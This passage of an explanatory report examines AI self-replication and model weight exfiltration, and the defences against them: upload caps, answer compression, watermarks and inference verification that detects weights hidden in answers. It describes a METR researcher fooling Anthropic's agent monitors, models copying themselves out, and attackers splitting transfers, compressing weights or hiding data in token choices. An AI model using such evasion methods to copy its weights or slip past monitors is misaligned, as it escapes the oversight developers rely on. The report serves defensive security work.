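O'Reilly's argument about size is even stronger for frontier models. A two-terabyte file is about 17 times as large as the one Palisade's agents moved. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos couldn't feasibly replicate at present because of the resources it would need. He was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack.

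But a large transfer reveals an attempt only if somebody is watching and can tell it from engineers' routine copying of models. Air and colleagues agree that detection is possible in principle, since a replicating agent also scans the network, starts new programs and puts unusual loads on the chips, but they doubt it would be fast enough. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant in which the median time for a company to detect an intrusion was ten days. A developer that met OpenAI's goal of responding within an hour would be far faster, but a model of this size could already be running elsewhere by then.

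The replication tests can't settle this disagreement because none of them reports how often a working monitor caught the model. Palisade left monitors out. AISI placed security measures around the weights in some RepliBench tasks, but its published scores measure whether models completed the tasks, not how many attempts raised an alarm. Anthropic's October tests removed some security steps.

METR tested working monitors, though with a person in the model's place and not specifically for copying weights. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic trying to evade the software that watches the company's agents for severe misbehaviour, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attempt. Advanced models rely on written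 reasoning for hard tasks, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade the monitors. This conclusion depends on the developer monitoring that reasoning.

An unmonitored test measures how often a model can finish when nobody interferes. Estimating the risk to a developer also requires knowing how often a monitor would stop it. Suppose a model finishes 81% of its attempts when unwatched, like Opus 4.6, and a monitor stops nine in ten attempts in time, whether or not they would have worked. About 8% of attempts would then succeed. If the monitor stopped only half of them, about 40% would succeed.

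The developer's response to an alarm matters just as much. If the developer blocks each attempt but lets the model keep working, ten attempts with an 8% chance of success each give the model a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer suspends the model at the first alarm, the chance stays close to 8% however many attempts the model would have made.

A more informative test would run on a replica of the developer's network with its usual monitors switched on. It would record whether the copy ran, when the first alarm went off, and how much of the file had left the network by then. In 2025, AISI named full-length tests in realistic security environments as a next step, and warned that the complexity of real systems would make them hard to build.

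## Can a limit on outgoing data stop or expose a copy of the weights?

An upload limit caps the rate or total amount of data that can leave the machines holding a model's weights. By setting one, the developer can reduce how much of the weights could leave before anyone intervenes. Such a limit would be useless for most secrets, because a password or a folder of emails is small enough to pass under any limit that people could still work with. Weights are much larger, and a language model's answers to its users are mostly short text, so a limit could slow the copying of weights while still letting the answers through.

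Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) that if a cap on outgoing data leaves enough room for a model's answers but not for its weights, the developer can serve customers normally while a full copy would take months or never finish. This would hold even if a thief had taken over every inference server, since the weights would still have to leave through the same capped connection.

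### How much text does a model write?

Greenblatt starts by estimating how much text a developer's best model will ever produce. Chinchilla scaling, a common rule for training, calls for about 20 tokens of training text per weight. He expects the best model to handle at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens in service as it saw in training, and possibly far fewer. If customers used it more than that, the company would have done better to spend the money on training a stronger model. The model also only reads many of these tokens, such as those in a document a user pastes in, and they don't have to leave the data centre. A top model might therefore write about as many tokens as it has weights, though Greenblatt is quite unsure of this ratio and calls it the main uncertainty in his proposal.

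The argument is weaker for a company's cheaper models. Developers train these on extra text to make them inexpensive to run, then use them for huge numbers of requests, so the models generate many more tokens per weight.

Greenblatt's next step is to compress the answers. A weaker model, whose loss the company could accept, runs both inside and outside the protected data centre. The data centre sends only the information that the outside copy needs to reconstruct the full answer for the user. Arithmetic coding uses very few bits for words that the weaker model would have predicted and more for surprising ones. Greenblatt hoped for 0.1 bits per token. A small experiment by Fabien Roger with open models achieved less than one bit per token, but Greenblatt thought 0.1 was unlikely without further measures.

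He calculated this for a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of eight billion people, the compressed output would take up 10 terabytes at 0.1 bits per token, a tenth of the size of the weights. At one bit per token, it would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the weights themselves. So the strongest version of the proposal, in which a model's entire lifetime output is smaller than the model, depends heavily on how well the output compresses.

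Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force a thief to break into the building. He gave about 60% to the weaker claim that compressing answers and limiting uploads is a useful defence even without such a guarantee. He wrote the post in about four hours, after 30 to 50 hours of thinking and discussion, and said he wasn't a security expert.

### How long would a copy take?

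The time to copy the weights follows from a simple formula:

time = size of the weights ÷ (outgoing rate × usable share)

The usable share is the fraction of the outgoing traffic that the thief can fill with weights. For a model of one terabyte, which is eight trillion bits, the formula gives these times:

| Outgoing connection | Whole connection usable | One tenth usable | One hundredth usable |
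|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 9 days | 93 days |
| A service sending 1,000 GB of answers a day | 1 day | 10 days | 100 days |

The last two rows describe nearly the same connection, because 1,000 gigabytes a day averages 93 megabits per second. A cap of 100 megabits per second would barely be enough for this service if its customers spread their requests evenly over the day. Because they don't, the cap has to be high enough for the busiest hour, which leaves spare capacity at night. A developer can limit how much of that capacity is used by capping the daily total as well as the speed.

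The first column is unrealistic for a busy service, because a thief who used the whole connection would cut off every customer. Greenblatt thought it would be hard to use much of the traffic unnoticed, since users read the answers and complain about odd ones. The largest share a thief could use depends mostly on whether the developer checks answers for hidden data.

### A barrier and a tripwire

A cap on outgoing data limits how much can leave, even if nobody notices the attempt. It also gives the security team a clear idea of normal traffic, so that a departure from it sets off an alarm. The same connection can have both a cap and an alarm set at a lower level.

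An alarm on outgoing data volume is good at catching fast copies. If a service normally sends 1,000 gigabytes a day, copying a one-terabyte model in a single day doubles the traffic. Copying it at 10 gigabytes a day takes 100 days but adds only 1%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The alarm can therefore force copying to be slow, but detecting slow copying requires another method.

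How much those extra days help depends on the daily chance of discovery. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume a fixed chance of 0.1% a day because attackers would keep their activity low enough to stay hidden. A 100-day copy would then succeed 90% of the time. The Mandiant report that Air and colleagues cite gives a median of ten days for companies to find intruders, which implies a daily chance of about 7% if the chance is constant. At that rate, a 100-day copy would succeed only once in a thousand attempts. Mandiant's figure is probably too optimistic here, because it can't include intrusions that nobody ever found. But because the results differ so much, a developer can conclude little from the length of the delay alone.

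The developer also has to decide where to enforce the cap. If the cap is a software rule, anyone who controls the computer it runs on can change it. This is a particular worry when the suspect is a model, because a company may let agents maintain its network settings. A device on the outgoing cable that cannot send faster than a fixed rate avoids this problem, as long as adjusting it requires physical access.

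Greenblatt suggests splitting the signal in the fibre-optic cable so that several separate devices count the same data. Some could come from different manufacturing processes, in case one supplier's hardware has a hidden flaw, and they could show their totals on an attached screen instead of connecting to the internet. Counting bytes is simple enough that engineers might even build the devices from scratch. The engineers would also have to account for information carried in other ways, such as the timing of messages. The devices would need to cover every cable out of the protected area, since the weights could leave through any cable without a cap.

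### Is the output still smaller than the weights?

After publishing the post, Greenblatt added a figure from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said the company generated around 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is about 600 gigabytes. Greenblatt guessed that a tenth of the words came from GPT-4 and that its weights took up about one terabyte. On those guesses, GPT-4's uncompressed answers would have matched the size of its weights in 17 days. Compressed to one bit per token, six months of answers would have come to only a quarter of a terabyte.

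Brown and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from different numbers. They assume that a model like GPT-4, with 3.6 terabytes of weights, has 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, which amounts to three terabytes a day. Altman's figure is also from the time of GPT-4, and both the number of users and the amount of text that agents write have grown since. Newer totals would need careful reading, because companies often count the tokens a model reads together with those it writes.

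Even by these older figures, a popular model's uncompressed output would probably soon exceed the size of its weights. The strongest form of the barrier therefore works only if answers are compressed or the model has few users. A model that a company uses only for its own research might have few enough users, but it could also be the model whose theft would matter most.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a model's answers can be compressed. Two of the paper's authors work at Anthropic, and the experiments used its Claude 4.5 models, of which Haiku is the smallest and Opus the largest. To compress chat transcripts losslessly, the researchers adapted a small model to topics such as programming or fiction. When they chose the topic automatically from the user's request, the text shrank to about 10% of its size as plain tokens, compared with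 18% for the unadapted model.

If an uncompressed token counts as 16 bits, 10% is about 1.6 bits per token. At four characters a token, the 1,000 gigabytes of daily answers in the example above would shrink to about 50 gigabytes. With a cap of 50 gigabytes a day, copying a one-terabyte model would take 20 days if the thief had the whole connection, and 200 days with a tenth of it.

Asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible roughly halved the size again. On competition mathematics problems, the rewritten and compressed answers were 3% to 4% of the original size, and choosing the most compressible version lowered accuracy by at most a few percentage points. Users would no longer receive the model's original wording, which might matter when they need a full explanation.

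The most extreme method works like the game Twenty Questions. Haiku drafts an answer outside the protected area and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. Opus answers from inside, which takes ten bits in total, and Haiku revises its draft. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially couldn't, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But on several of the easier tests, Haiku did almost as well when it answered its own questions. On one set of school mathematics problems, it solved 19% alone and 23% with Opus's help. In the main experiment, Opus was also given the correct answer, which it wouldn't have in real use. The ten bits therefore can't yet replace a strong model's full answer.

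Rinberg and colleagues suggest that developers could set stricter caps for more capable models, with a weaker model outside writing the text that users see. But the compression works only if both copies of the small model produce exactly the same output, and ordinary variation between chips can make their outputs differ and the answer unreadable. Compressed data also looks random, so the developer has to unpack an answer before checking it for anything suspicious. And anyone with access to a model can use the same techniques to pack more stolen information into each bit.

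### What if the weights are compressed?

Everything so far assumes that the thief sends the weights at full size. Companies already run models at a half or a quarter of their trained size by storing each weight with fewer bits. Brown and colleagues studied how much further a thief could compress them. A company needs a compressed model that still runs quickly and well, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it afterwards with more training.

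They tested this on two of Alibaba's open Qwen2 models, which originally store each weight in 16 bits. They measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight after compression | Times smaller | MMLU score after repair | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
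| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11 | 48.5 | 70.5 |

The paper's headline claim of 16-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs" comes from the second row, where the smaller model lost only 1.6 points. The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression, but it got 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller model, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The paper suggests that bigger models may compress better, perhaps 160-fold for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3. That estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and nobody ran the compressed model to see whether it still worked.

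A developer setting a cap can therefore reasonably plan for 14-fold compression, but 160-fold is speculative. The possible reduction also depends on how the company already stores the model. A model stored at four bits per weight has already been compressed fourfold, so getting it down to 1.15 bits would shrink it only another 3.5 times. A one-terabyte file would become about 290 gigabytes, and the 20 days in the earlier example would fall to about six.

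Compressing the weights also keeps processors busy inside the company, which Brown and colleagues concede the defender might detect. Repairing the compressed model then requires training hardware somewhere else. A billion tokens is only about 0.01% of the data Alibaba used to train Qwen2, but even a short training run on a frontier model would take many chips, and a model that had just copied itself out would have to find them.

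To estimate the effect on a theft, Brown and colleagues used the formula above with a compression factor. In their scenario, the defender checks that all outgoing traffic has the expected format, and the thief controls up to 200,000 of the service's 100 million daily accounts. At most a tenth of what those accounts receive can carry stolen data. With text alone, the usable share is therefore 0.02% of the total. The times below were calculated with the formula for a model of 3.6 terabytes, using the upper end of their assumptions.

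| What the average user receives each day | Full-size weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same, plus one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

At the assumed 0.1% daily chance of detection, 32-fold compression would raise the thief's chance of success in the text-only case from under 1% to 83%. The model treats that daily chance as fixed, although a thief who sends more data in a day should be easier to notice. The copy would also probably be much worse than the original, because 32-fold is slightly beyond the most severe compression tested on Qwen2-1.5B.

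The type of output a service produces affects the time needed to copy out the weights even more than compression does. Adding one image a day cuts that time about fifty-fold, because an image takes up so much more space than text. The paper proposes keeping the language model's servers separate from the machines that make images, speech and video. The language model would then send those machines only a short description, so the low cap on outgoing data could stay in place around the weights.

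### Making the weights harder to steal or easier to trace

Brown and colleagues also tried changing the weights themselves. Extra training to make a model harder to compress increased the size of the compressed file by only about 3% to 10%. They also tested regularly rearranging the weights, which Greenblatt had also suggested, in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. In their tests, a thief could undo this with little effort for a single layer, but recovering a whole model looked much harder.

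They were most optimistic about forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks in the weights that record where and when the developer made a particular copy. The developer changes many weights very slightly, in a pattern that only it can read. If each data centre's copy carries its own mark, investigators can tell from a stolen file which site it came from and roughly when it left. In the experiment, adding a 128-bit mark to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the team could still read it without errors after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens.

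A watermark can't stop a transfer or raise an alarm during one. It helps only once somebody has found the copy and can examine its weights, which is unlikely if the copy runs on a private server. The test was also mild, since a thief repairing a heavily compressed model would train it on far more than 1.2 million tokens, and the team didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. A watermark is still easy enough to add that it's worth having, because a developer who knows which site leaked also knows where to look for the intruder.

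### Many servers leaking at once

Limits on individual servers can give a false sense of security, because many servers can each send a different piece of the model. If 1,000 inference servers may each send one gigabyte a day, one server would need almost three years to send a one-terabyte model, but all 1,000 could send it in a day. A commenter on Greenblatt's post made the same point about users, noting that a billion sessions a month, each leaking 128 bytes, would send out 640 gigabytes in about five months.

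To cover a copy split across several servers, a limit has to apply to their total outgoing data. A cap on the cable that leaves the building does this, however the servers divide the work. A company that runs the same model in several data centres also has to add up the caps at each one. If each of five sites has a cap that would delay a full copy by 20 days, a thief who controlled all five could finish in four. For Anthropic, this sum would include the data centres at Amazon, Google and Microsoft that hold Claude's weights.

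A limit of 50 gigabytes a day still lets a terabyte out every 20 days, so the weights can be copied out slowly without ever exceeding it. Keeping a running total for each account and destination would make it easier to spot one that receives far more data than it should. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* adds a further check.

A 2025 paper mainly about checking a model's answers recommends letting a message leave an inference server only if it matches an incoming request. A model then couldn't start a transfer on its own, because someone outside would have to keep requesting pieces of the weights. The paper pairs this rule with identity checks on the people who send requests.

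### What Anthropic has deployed

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections have included a limit on outgoing data since May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), security systems can block the traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a possible theft. The limit is therefore meant to help detect theft as well as restrict how much data can leave.

The company called the controls preliminary and more experimental than its other measures, most of which follow established practice elsewhere. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of the company, so they weren't yet that low in May 2025. The report doesn't give a number for the limit, so outsiders can't put it into the formula.

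To set a limit on outgoing data, Anthropic had to find out which data was leaving its systems and why. It says this improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions even before the limits were tight. Any company that did the same would probably discover undocumented transfers, and each one it explained or stopped would make the remaining traffic easier to monitor.

Anthropic described the controls as a step towards keeping the weights on isolated networks, with no outside connection, if that became necessary. In a 2026 update to its safety roadmap, however, it said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, though it still planned to finish the first phase of the work. If that is right, Anthropic will have to rely more on limits on connected networks in the meantime. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far it has tightened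 those limits, because it leaves some details of its current protections out of the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers.

The detectors for high data volume that OpenAI planned after the July 2026 intrusion are also a tripwire. They would act as a cap only if something also stopped the traffic at a fixed limit.

### The draft SL5 standard and the needs of research

The most demanding public proposal is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. It adds a requirement for physical limits on bandwidth to SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", an item in a US government catalogue of security controls. The limits apply to "weight enclaves", small isolated networks that contain the weights and the systems that need direct access to them. Hardware has to enforce the limits so that they hold even if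 nobody detects an attempt to copy the weights. The company also has to run regular exfiltration tests and monitor the traffic for unusual patterns and hidden data.

The standard assumes, as Greenblatt does, that the weights are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and it calls for other controls where they aren't. Companies would set the cap according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect. The draft gives no numbers and lists the right thresholds as an open question. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but it notes that contributing doesn't imply endorsement. Their involvement also isn't evidence that either company has built such an enclave.

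Researchers are the hardest users to fit under a cap, because they may run a model on millions of test questions and download all the answers, or study the weights directly. Training is harder still, because the machines constantly exchange updates that can be as large as the model. The draft's solution is to put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, so their traffic doesn't cross the boundary. Output that must leave can be reduced first, for example by sending only the final answer without the model's reasoning, or by summarizing many results.

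Moving work inside the enclave saves bandwidth, but it also brings more people and programs close to the weights, where the cap offers no protection. The draft tries to limit this risk by allowing only tested and digitally signed code in the enclave. AI models would run their experiments outside it, in confined environments on the wider network. This works for an agent that only needs answers from the inference server, but it would slow research that involves changing the model.

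Greenblatt proposes a middle zone instead. Researchers would work on computers next to the data centre that holds the weights, with a fast but limited connection to it. A second, tighter limit would apply to data leaving the zone. The weights might still leak to the researchers' computers, but that would be less serious than a leak outside the zone, because the developer owns those computers, can search them, and can restrict how many powerful chips they have.

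The cap may cause the most difficulty for training spread over several sites. The draft confines each enclave to one building and forbids direct network links between enclaves, so any data above the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible, and mention one speculative alternative in which sites exchange their updates by disk once a day. Disks help defend against models because a model can't carry them, but a human thief could steal one during delivery, so each delivery needs its own guards and records.

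A company that isn't ready for a strict limit on outgoing data will probably start by allowing exceptions, such as a temporary higher limit when engineers move a model to a new data centre. A theft would be easiest to miss during these exceptions. Recording the expected size and destination of each move in advance would let the security team check that no more data left than planned and that the higher limit ended on time.

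### Secrets too small for a cap

No workable limit protects a small file. At 50 gigabytes a day, a megabyte of source code gets out in under two seconds, and a password almost instantly. The methods behind a model are also small enough to get out quickly. RAND notes that they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, so a company can't gather them in one guarded place as it can the weights. It estimates that improvements in these methods are worth roughly a threefold increase in computing power each year, which makes them valuable to a competitor even without the weights.

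Small models could also be stolen under the same cap. A model with 15 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 30 gigabytes and could be sent out in about 14 hours. A thief might try to train a small imitation of a large model inside the data centre and steal that instead. Greenblatt thinks this would be hard to hide because the training would occupy many chips for a long time. Checking running programs against a list of approvals, as for a rogue internal deployment, would therefore be a better defence here than the cap.

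## Can weights hidden in ordinary model answers be detected?

A developer can forbid its inference servers to open outgoing connections, cap the volume of data that leaves them, and match every message to a request. But it can't stop them from sending answers, because customers pay for those. Whoever controls an inference server could therefore hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. A service that sends 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day could, in principle, send out a one-terabyte model this way in about a day, without its total traffic looking larger than usual.

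The attacker may be a thief, an employee, or a model that has changed the software on its own inference server. In each case the developer can learn little from the volume of data, so it has to examine the answers.

The simplest check looks for text that doesn't read like an answer. A pattern filter flags features such as long runs of random characters. A perplexity filter, which Karvonen (2024) proposed in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, uses a small language model to measure how improbable each word of an answer is. Ordinary prose scores low, while weights written out as text would score very high. The filter can run after the answers have gone out, so it needn't slow the service. Many false alarms are acceptable, because even if the company let 100 megabytes of flagged text through each day, copying out a two-terabyte model that way would take 20,000 days.

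Both kinds of filter miss data hidden in text that reads naturally. One reader of Karvonen's post added that text predictable enough to pass the filter is also easy to compress, so the company would gain more by compressing it and lowering the upload limit.

### How a seed fixes the answer

To find data hidden in natural text, the developer has to know whether the model would have given the same answer without the hidden data. The same question can produce a different answer each time, but the variation comes mostly from random numbers. A computer generates these from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same random numbers.

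At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the server's software then picks one token, favouring high scores. As Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues explain in *DiFR* (2025), most modern servers do this with a method called Gumbel-Max. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

total for a token = its score + T × its random number

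T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. Suppose T is 1, "cat" has a score of 5.0 and "dog" 4.8, and the seed produces the random numbers 0.1 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog". The totals are 5.1 and 5.4, so the software picks "dog". Anyone with the same model, the same preceding text and the same seed will also get "dog". If the server sent "cat" instead, the mismatch needs an explanation.

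Inference verification applies this check to a whole service. It is the main subject of the 2025 paper that recommended matching outgoing messages to requests, and four of that paper's five authors also worked on *DiFR*. The company logs each request and answer, with the seed and the exact version of the model. A separate verification server re-runs a random sample of these records on a trusted copy of the model, and the security team investigates any large discrepancies.

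Re-running an answer takes less computing time than writing it. A model writes one token at a time, but the verification server already has the complete text, so it can compute the scores at every position in a single pass. Karvonen and colleagues report that this processes three to five times as many tokens per second. The single pass also keeps one mismatch from affecting the rest of the comparison. If the server wrote "the cat sat on" and a word-by-word replay chose "beside" instead of "on", everything after that would differ. The verification server avoids this by scoring each token based on the text that the customer received up to that point.

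The company doesn't need to check many answers if tampering is at all common. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The researchers estimated that one verification chip could serve about 200,000 chips that generate answers. But sampling a tampered answer helps only if the check can recognise it, and honest servers also produce mismatches.

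### Why honest machines disagree

Computers round numbers, and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. For example, if a machine that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Real chips keep more digits, but a model's answer depends on an enormous number of such additions.

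The order in which a chip adds numbers varies with the load on the server. *Vosti* (2026), a paper on making models' answers reproducible, explains that servers process several customers' requests together, and that the group changes as requests arrive and finish. The chip's software uses a different way of adding depending on the group's size. The order also differs between types of chip. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, a tiny difference in a score may change which parts handle the token.

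Rounding changes the chosen token only if two totals are almost equal. An error of 0.01 makes no difference when "dog" has 5.4 and "cat" has 5.1, but it could reverse the result if "cat" had 5.395. This is rare enough for the check to work. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible tokens.

In the original paper on the scheme, researchers measured the effect on a commercial service by sending OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times. The answers branched, but about 95% of the points in the resulting tree had only one next token, and most of the others had two. When the researchers ran a Llama model on their own hardware, 99.8% of the points had only one. Much of the noise therefore seems to come from busy, shared servers rather than from the models.

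A company could try to remove the noise instead of allowing for it. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab published a method in September 2025 that gave identical answers in 1,000 runs but cut the number of tokens a server could process by about 61.5%. Another team later reduced the loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing exact reproducibility could slow every request in its group, cutting throughput by 56%, and suggests that this is why companies mostly use the method only for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) tries to reduce the loss by padding the groups so that a request always runs in a group of the same shape.

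If one of these methods became efficient enough to use, any mismatch on identical hardware and software would be suspicious, and data could not be hidden in the answers without causing a detectable mismatch. The company would still need the log and the verification server to find it.

### Telling rounding from tampering

A mismatch is more suspicious the further the sent token falls short of the expected one. *DiFR* measures this with a simple score:

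gap = total of the expected token − total of the token sent

If the server sent the expected token, the gap is zero. If it sent "cat" in the first example above, the gap is 0.3. The original paper takes the further step of estimating how likely ordinary noise was to produce the sent token under that seed. It calls this the fixed-seed sampling likelihood. In the simplified form used by Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, the formula is:

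likelihood score = log Φ(−gap ÷ (σ√2))

Here σ is the assumed size of the noise, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal random number falls below the value in brackets. The expected token has a gap of zero and a score of about −0.69, the highest possible. With σ set to 1 and a cutoff of −5, a token fails if its gap exceeds about 3.5. A company would choose the cutoff by scoring harmless answers from machines it trusts and deciding how many false alarms it can accept.

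The likelihood score isn't perfect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion weights, about 0.1% of properly chosen tokens got the worst possible rating. The original paper therefore adds a second test, which asks how highly the model itself ranked the token before the software added the random numbers. The result is three classes:

- A token is safe if it passes the likelihood test.
- It is suspicious if it fails that test but was among the model's top choices, for which the paper highlights a cutoff of rank eight.
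- It is dangerous if it fails both tests.

To find hidden data, the verification server has to check how the software chose the tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also developed a way to compare compressed summaries of the model's internal calculations, which detects a faulty model after very few tokens. But this method shows only that the calculations fit the text, and somebody could write any text and then compute matching summaries for it.

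### How much could still get out?

The scheme's main attraction is that it limits what an attacker could hide without anyone having to guess the method. If only one token would pass the check at some position, an attacker who wants to avoid detection has no choice there and can't convey anything. If two would pass, the choice between them can carry one bit, and if eight would pass, it can carry three. The limit for a whole answer is the sum over its positions:

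hidden bits ≤ log₂(tokens that pass at position 1) + log₂(tokens that pass at position 2) + …

Suppose two tokens would pass at 2% of positions and only one at the rest. Hidden data would then be limited to an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 17 bits for a completely free choice from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

The researchers tested four open models on 500 prompts from real users, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left less than 0.5% of the channel usable, which slows an attacker by a factor of at least 200, so a copy that would have taken about one day would take more than 200. Longer prompts, of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, weakened the results slightly.

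The factor of 200 compares the check with no defence at all. The gain is smaller for a company that already filters its answers, because an attacker who chose tokens freely would produce gibberish, which a perplexity filter would catch. In the compression experiments on Claude's answers, ordinary chat text took up about 1.6 bits per token. Verification would leave an attacker about 0.085 bits per token, which is half a percent of 17 bits. For text like that, it would therefore slow an attacker who already had to write naturally by a factor of about 20 at most.

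The limit is a worst case that assumes the attacker's outside accomplice has an exact copy of the model's probabilities. The researchers expect real attacks to achieve much less. However, their tests used ordinary prompts, and *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) finds that an attacker who also controls the prompts can halve the slowdown, to about 100 times.

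The original paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate of less than 0.01%, while its discussion says only that the rate is "minimal". Even at one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, a 500-token answer would have about a 5% chance of containing one. A service that writes 1,000 gigabytes a day produces roughly 250 billion tokens, so checking one answer in 10,000 would still raise about 2,500 false alarms a day, too many for any security team to treat each as a possible theft.

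The company therefore has to combine the results from many tokens, and the paper doesn't specify how. The company could add up suspicious tokens by customer, server or building. An attack spread over many customers might be visible only in the totals for a server, and vice versa.

### What the company has to trust

The limit on hidden data holds only if the verification server runs the right code and the log contains every answer exactly as sent, with no way for anyone to alter it later. The choice of answers to check must be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew which ones would be checked could hide data only in the others. The paper also assumes that no data escapes in other ways, such as through the timing of replies.

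The random numbers also need protection, because the guarantee weakens sharply if an attacker can influence them. The paper's description of the threat allows outside users to choose their own seeds, but its list of assumptions rules this out. A company should generate the seeds itself, preferably on a machine that the inference server cannot control.

It is harder to decide how similar the verification server should be to the servers it checks. Identical machines and software give fewer harmless mismatches. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from two types of Nvidia chip, their method missed some of the smallest faults in Qwen3-30B-A3B that it caught on matching equipment. But if the verification server runs the same software as the servers it checks, a change that compromises one may compromise the other, especially if the same agents maintain them. The paper suggests using separate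 software for verification, or an older version from before any suspected intrusion. It also suggests using several verification servers, each run by an independent team. These servers need to send little beyond their verdicts, so the company can give them a much lower upload limit.

The tests also left out speculative decoding, a common method for speeding up answers. A small model drafts tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, so more tokens could pass the check. That would leave more room for hidden data unless the company also verified the small model's drafts.

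Companies have a reason to build such a system even if they think theft is unlikely, because it also finds ordinary faults. *DiFR* could detect within 300 tokens that a server was running a version of the model reduced to four bits per weight. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and made its models put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Re-running a sample of answers every day would have a good chance of catching such a fault much sooner.

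### Adding up the evidence

A patient attacker may leave too little evidence in any one answer to justify an alarm. Combining evidence across answers helps, but an ordinary statistical test is designed to be run once. If the company repeats a test with a 1% false-alarm rate after every new answer, it will eventually get a false alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed a test that the company can run after every answer, indefinitely, while the chance of ever getting a false alarm stays at or below 1%.

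Their test checks whether each answer contains a mismatch at a position where the expected token won by a clear margin, which rounding seldom causes. Checking for any mismatch at all would be of little use, because between 41% and 87% of harmless answers contain one, depending on the model. The test uses seven versions of the margin check, with margins from zero upwards, and keeps a separate record of evidence for each.

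The researchers first measured how often harmless answers gave a "yes". They used only 125 answers, so the observed rate could be too low by chance, and they therefore used a cautious upper estimate. If five of the 125 answers gave a "yes", for example, the observed rate would be 4%, but the test would allow for a true rate of about 13%.

The evidence starts at 1. After each answer, the test multiplies it by:

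1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no", and q is the upper estimate of the harmless rate. The test sets λ from earlier answers only. λ is zero unless the rate of "yes" results in those answers exceeds q, and it grows with the excess. Suppose q is 13% and about half of the answers so far have given a "yes". Each new "yes" multiplies the evidence by about 3.8, and each "no" multiplies it by about 0.57. Seven of each would raise the evidence from 1 to about 260.

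The alarm goes off when the average of the seven records reaches 200. On harmless traffic, the evidence doesn't grow on average, just as a gambler's money doesn't in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar and never borrows has at most a one in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 dollars, however long the game lasts. The same bound applies to false alarms and takes up half of the 1% false-alarm limit. The other half covers the chance that the upper estimates of the harmless rates were too low.

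### What the sequential test caught

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested one attacker who knows the seed and one who doesn't. Only the attacker who knows the seed can tell which token the verification server expects, and can therefore make tampering look more like rounding. For each setting, the researchers built 1,000 streams of 250 answers by drawing repeatedly from one set of 250 answers. They tested the attacker who knows the seed at three leak rates.

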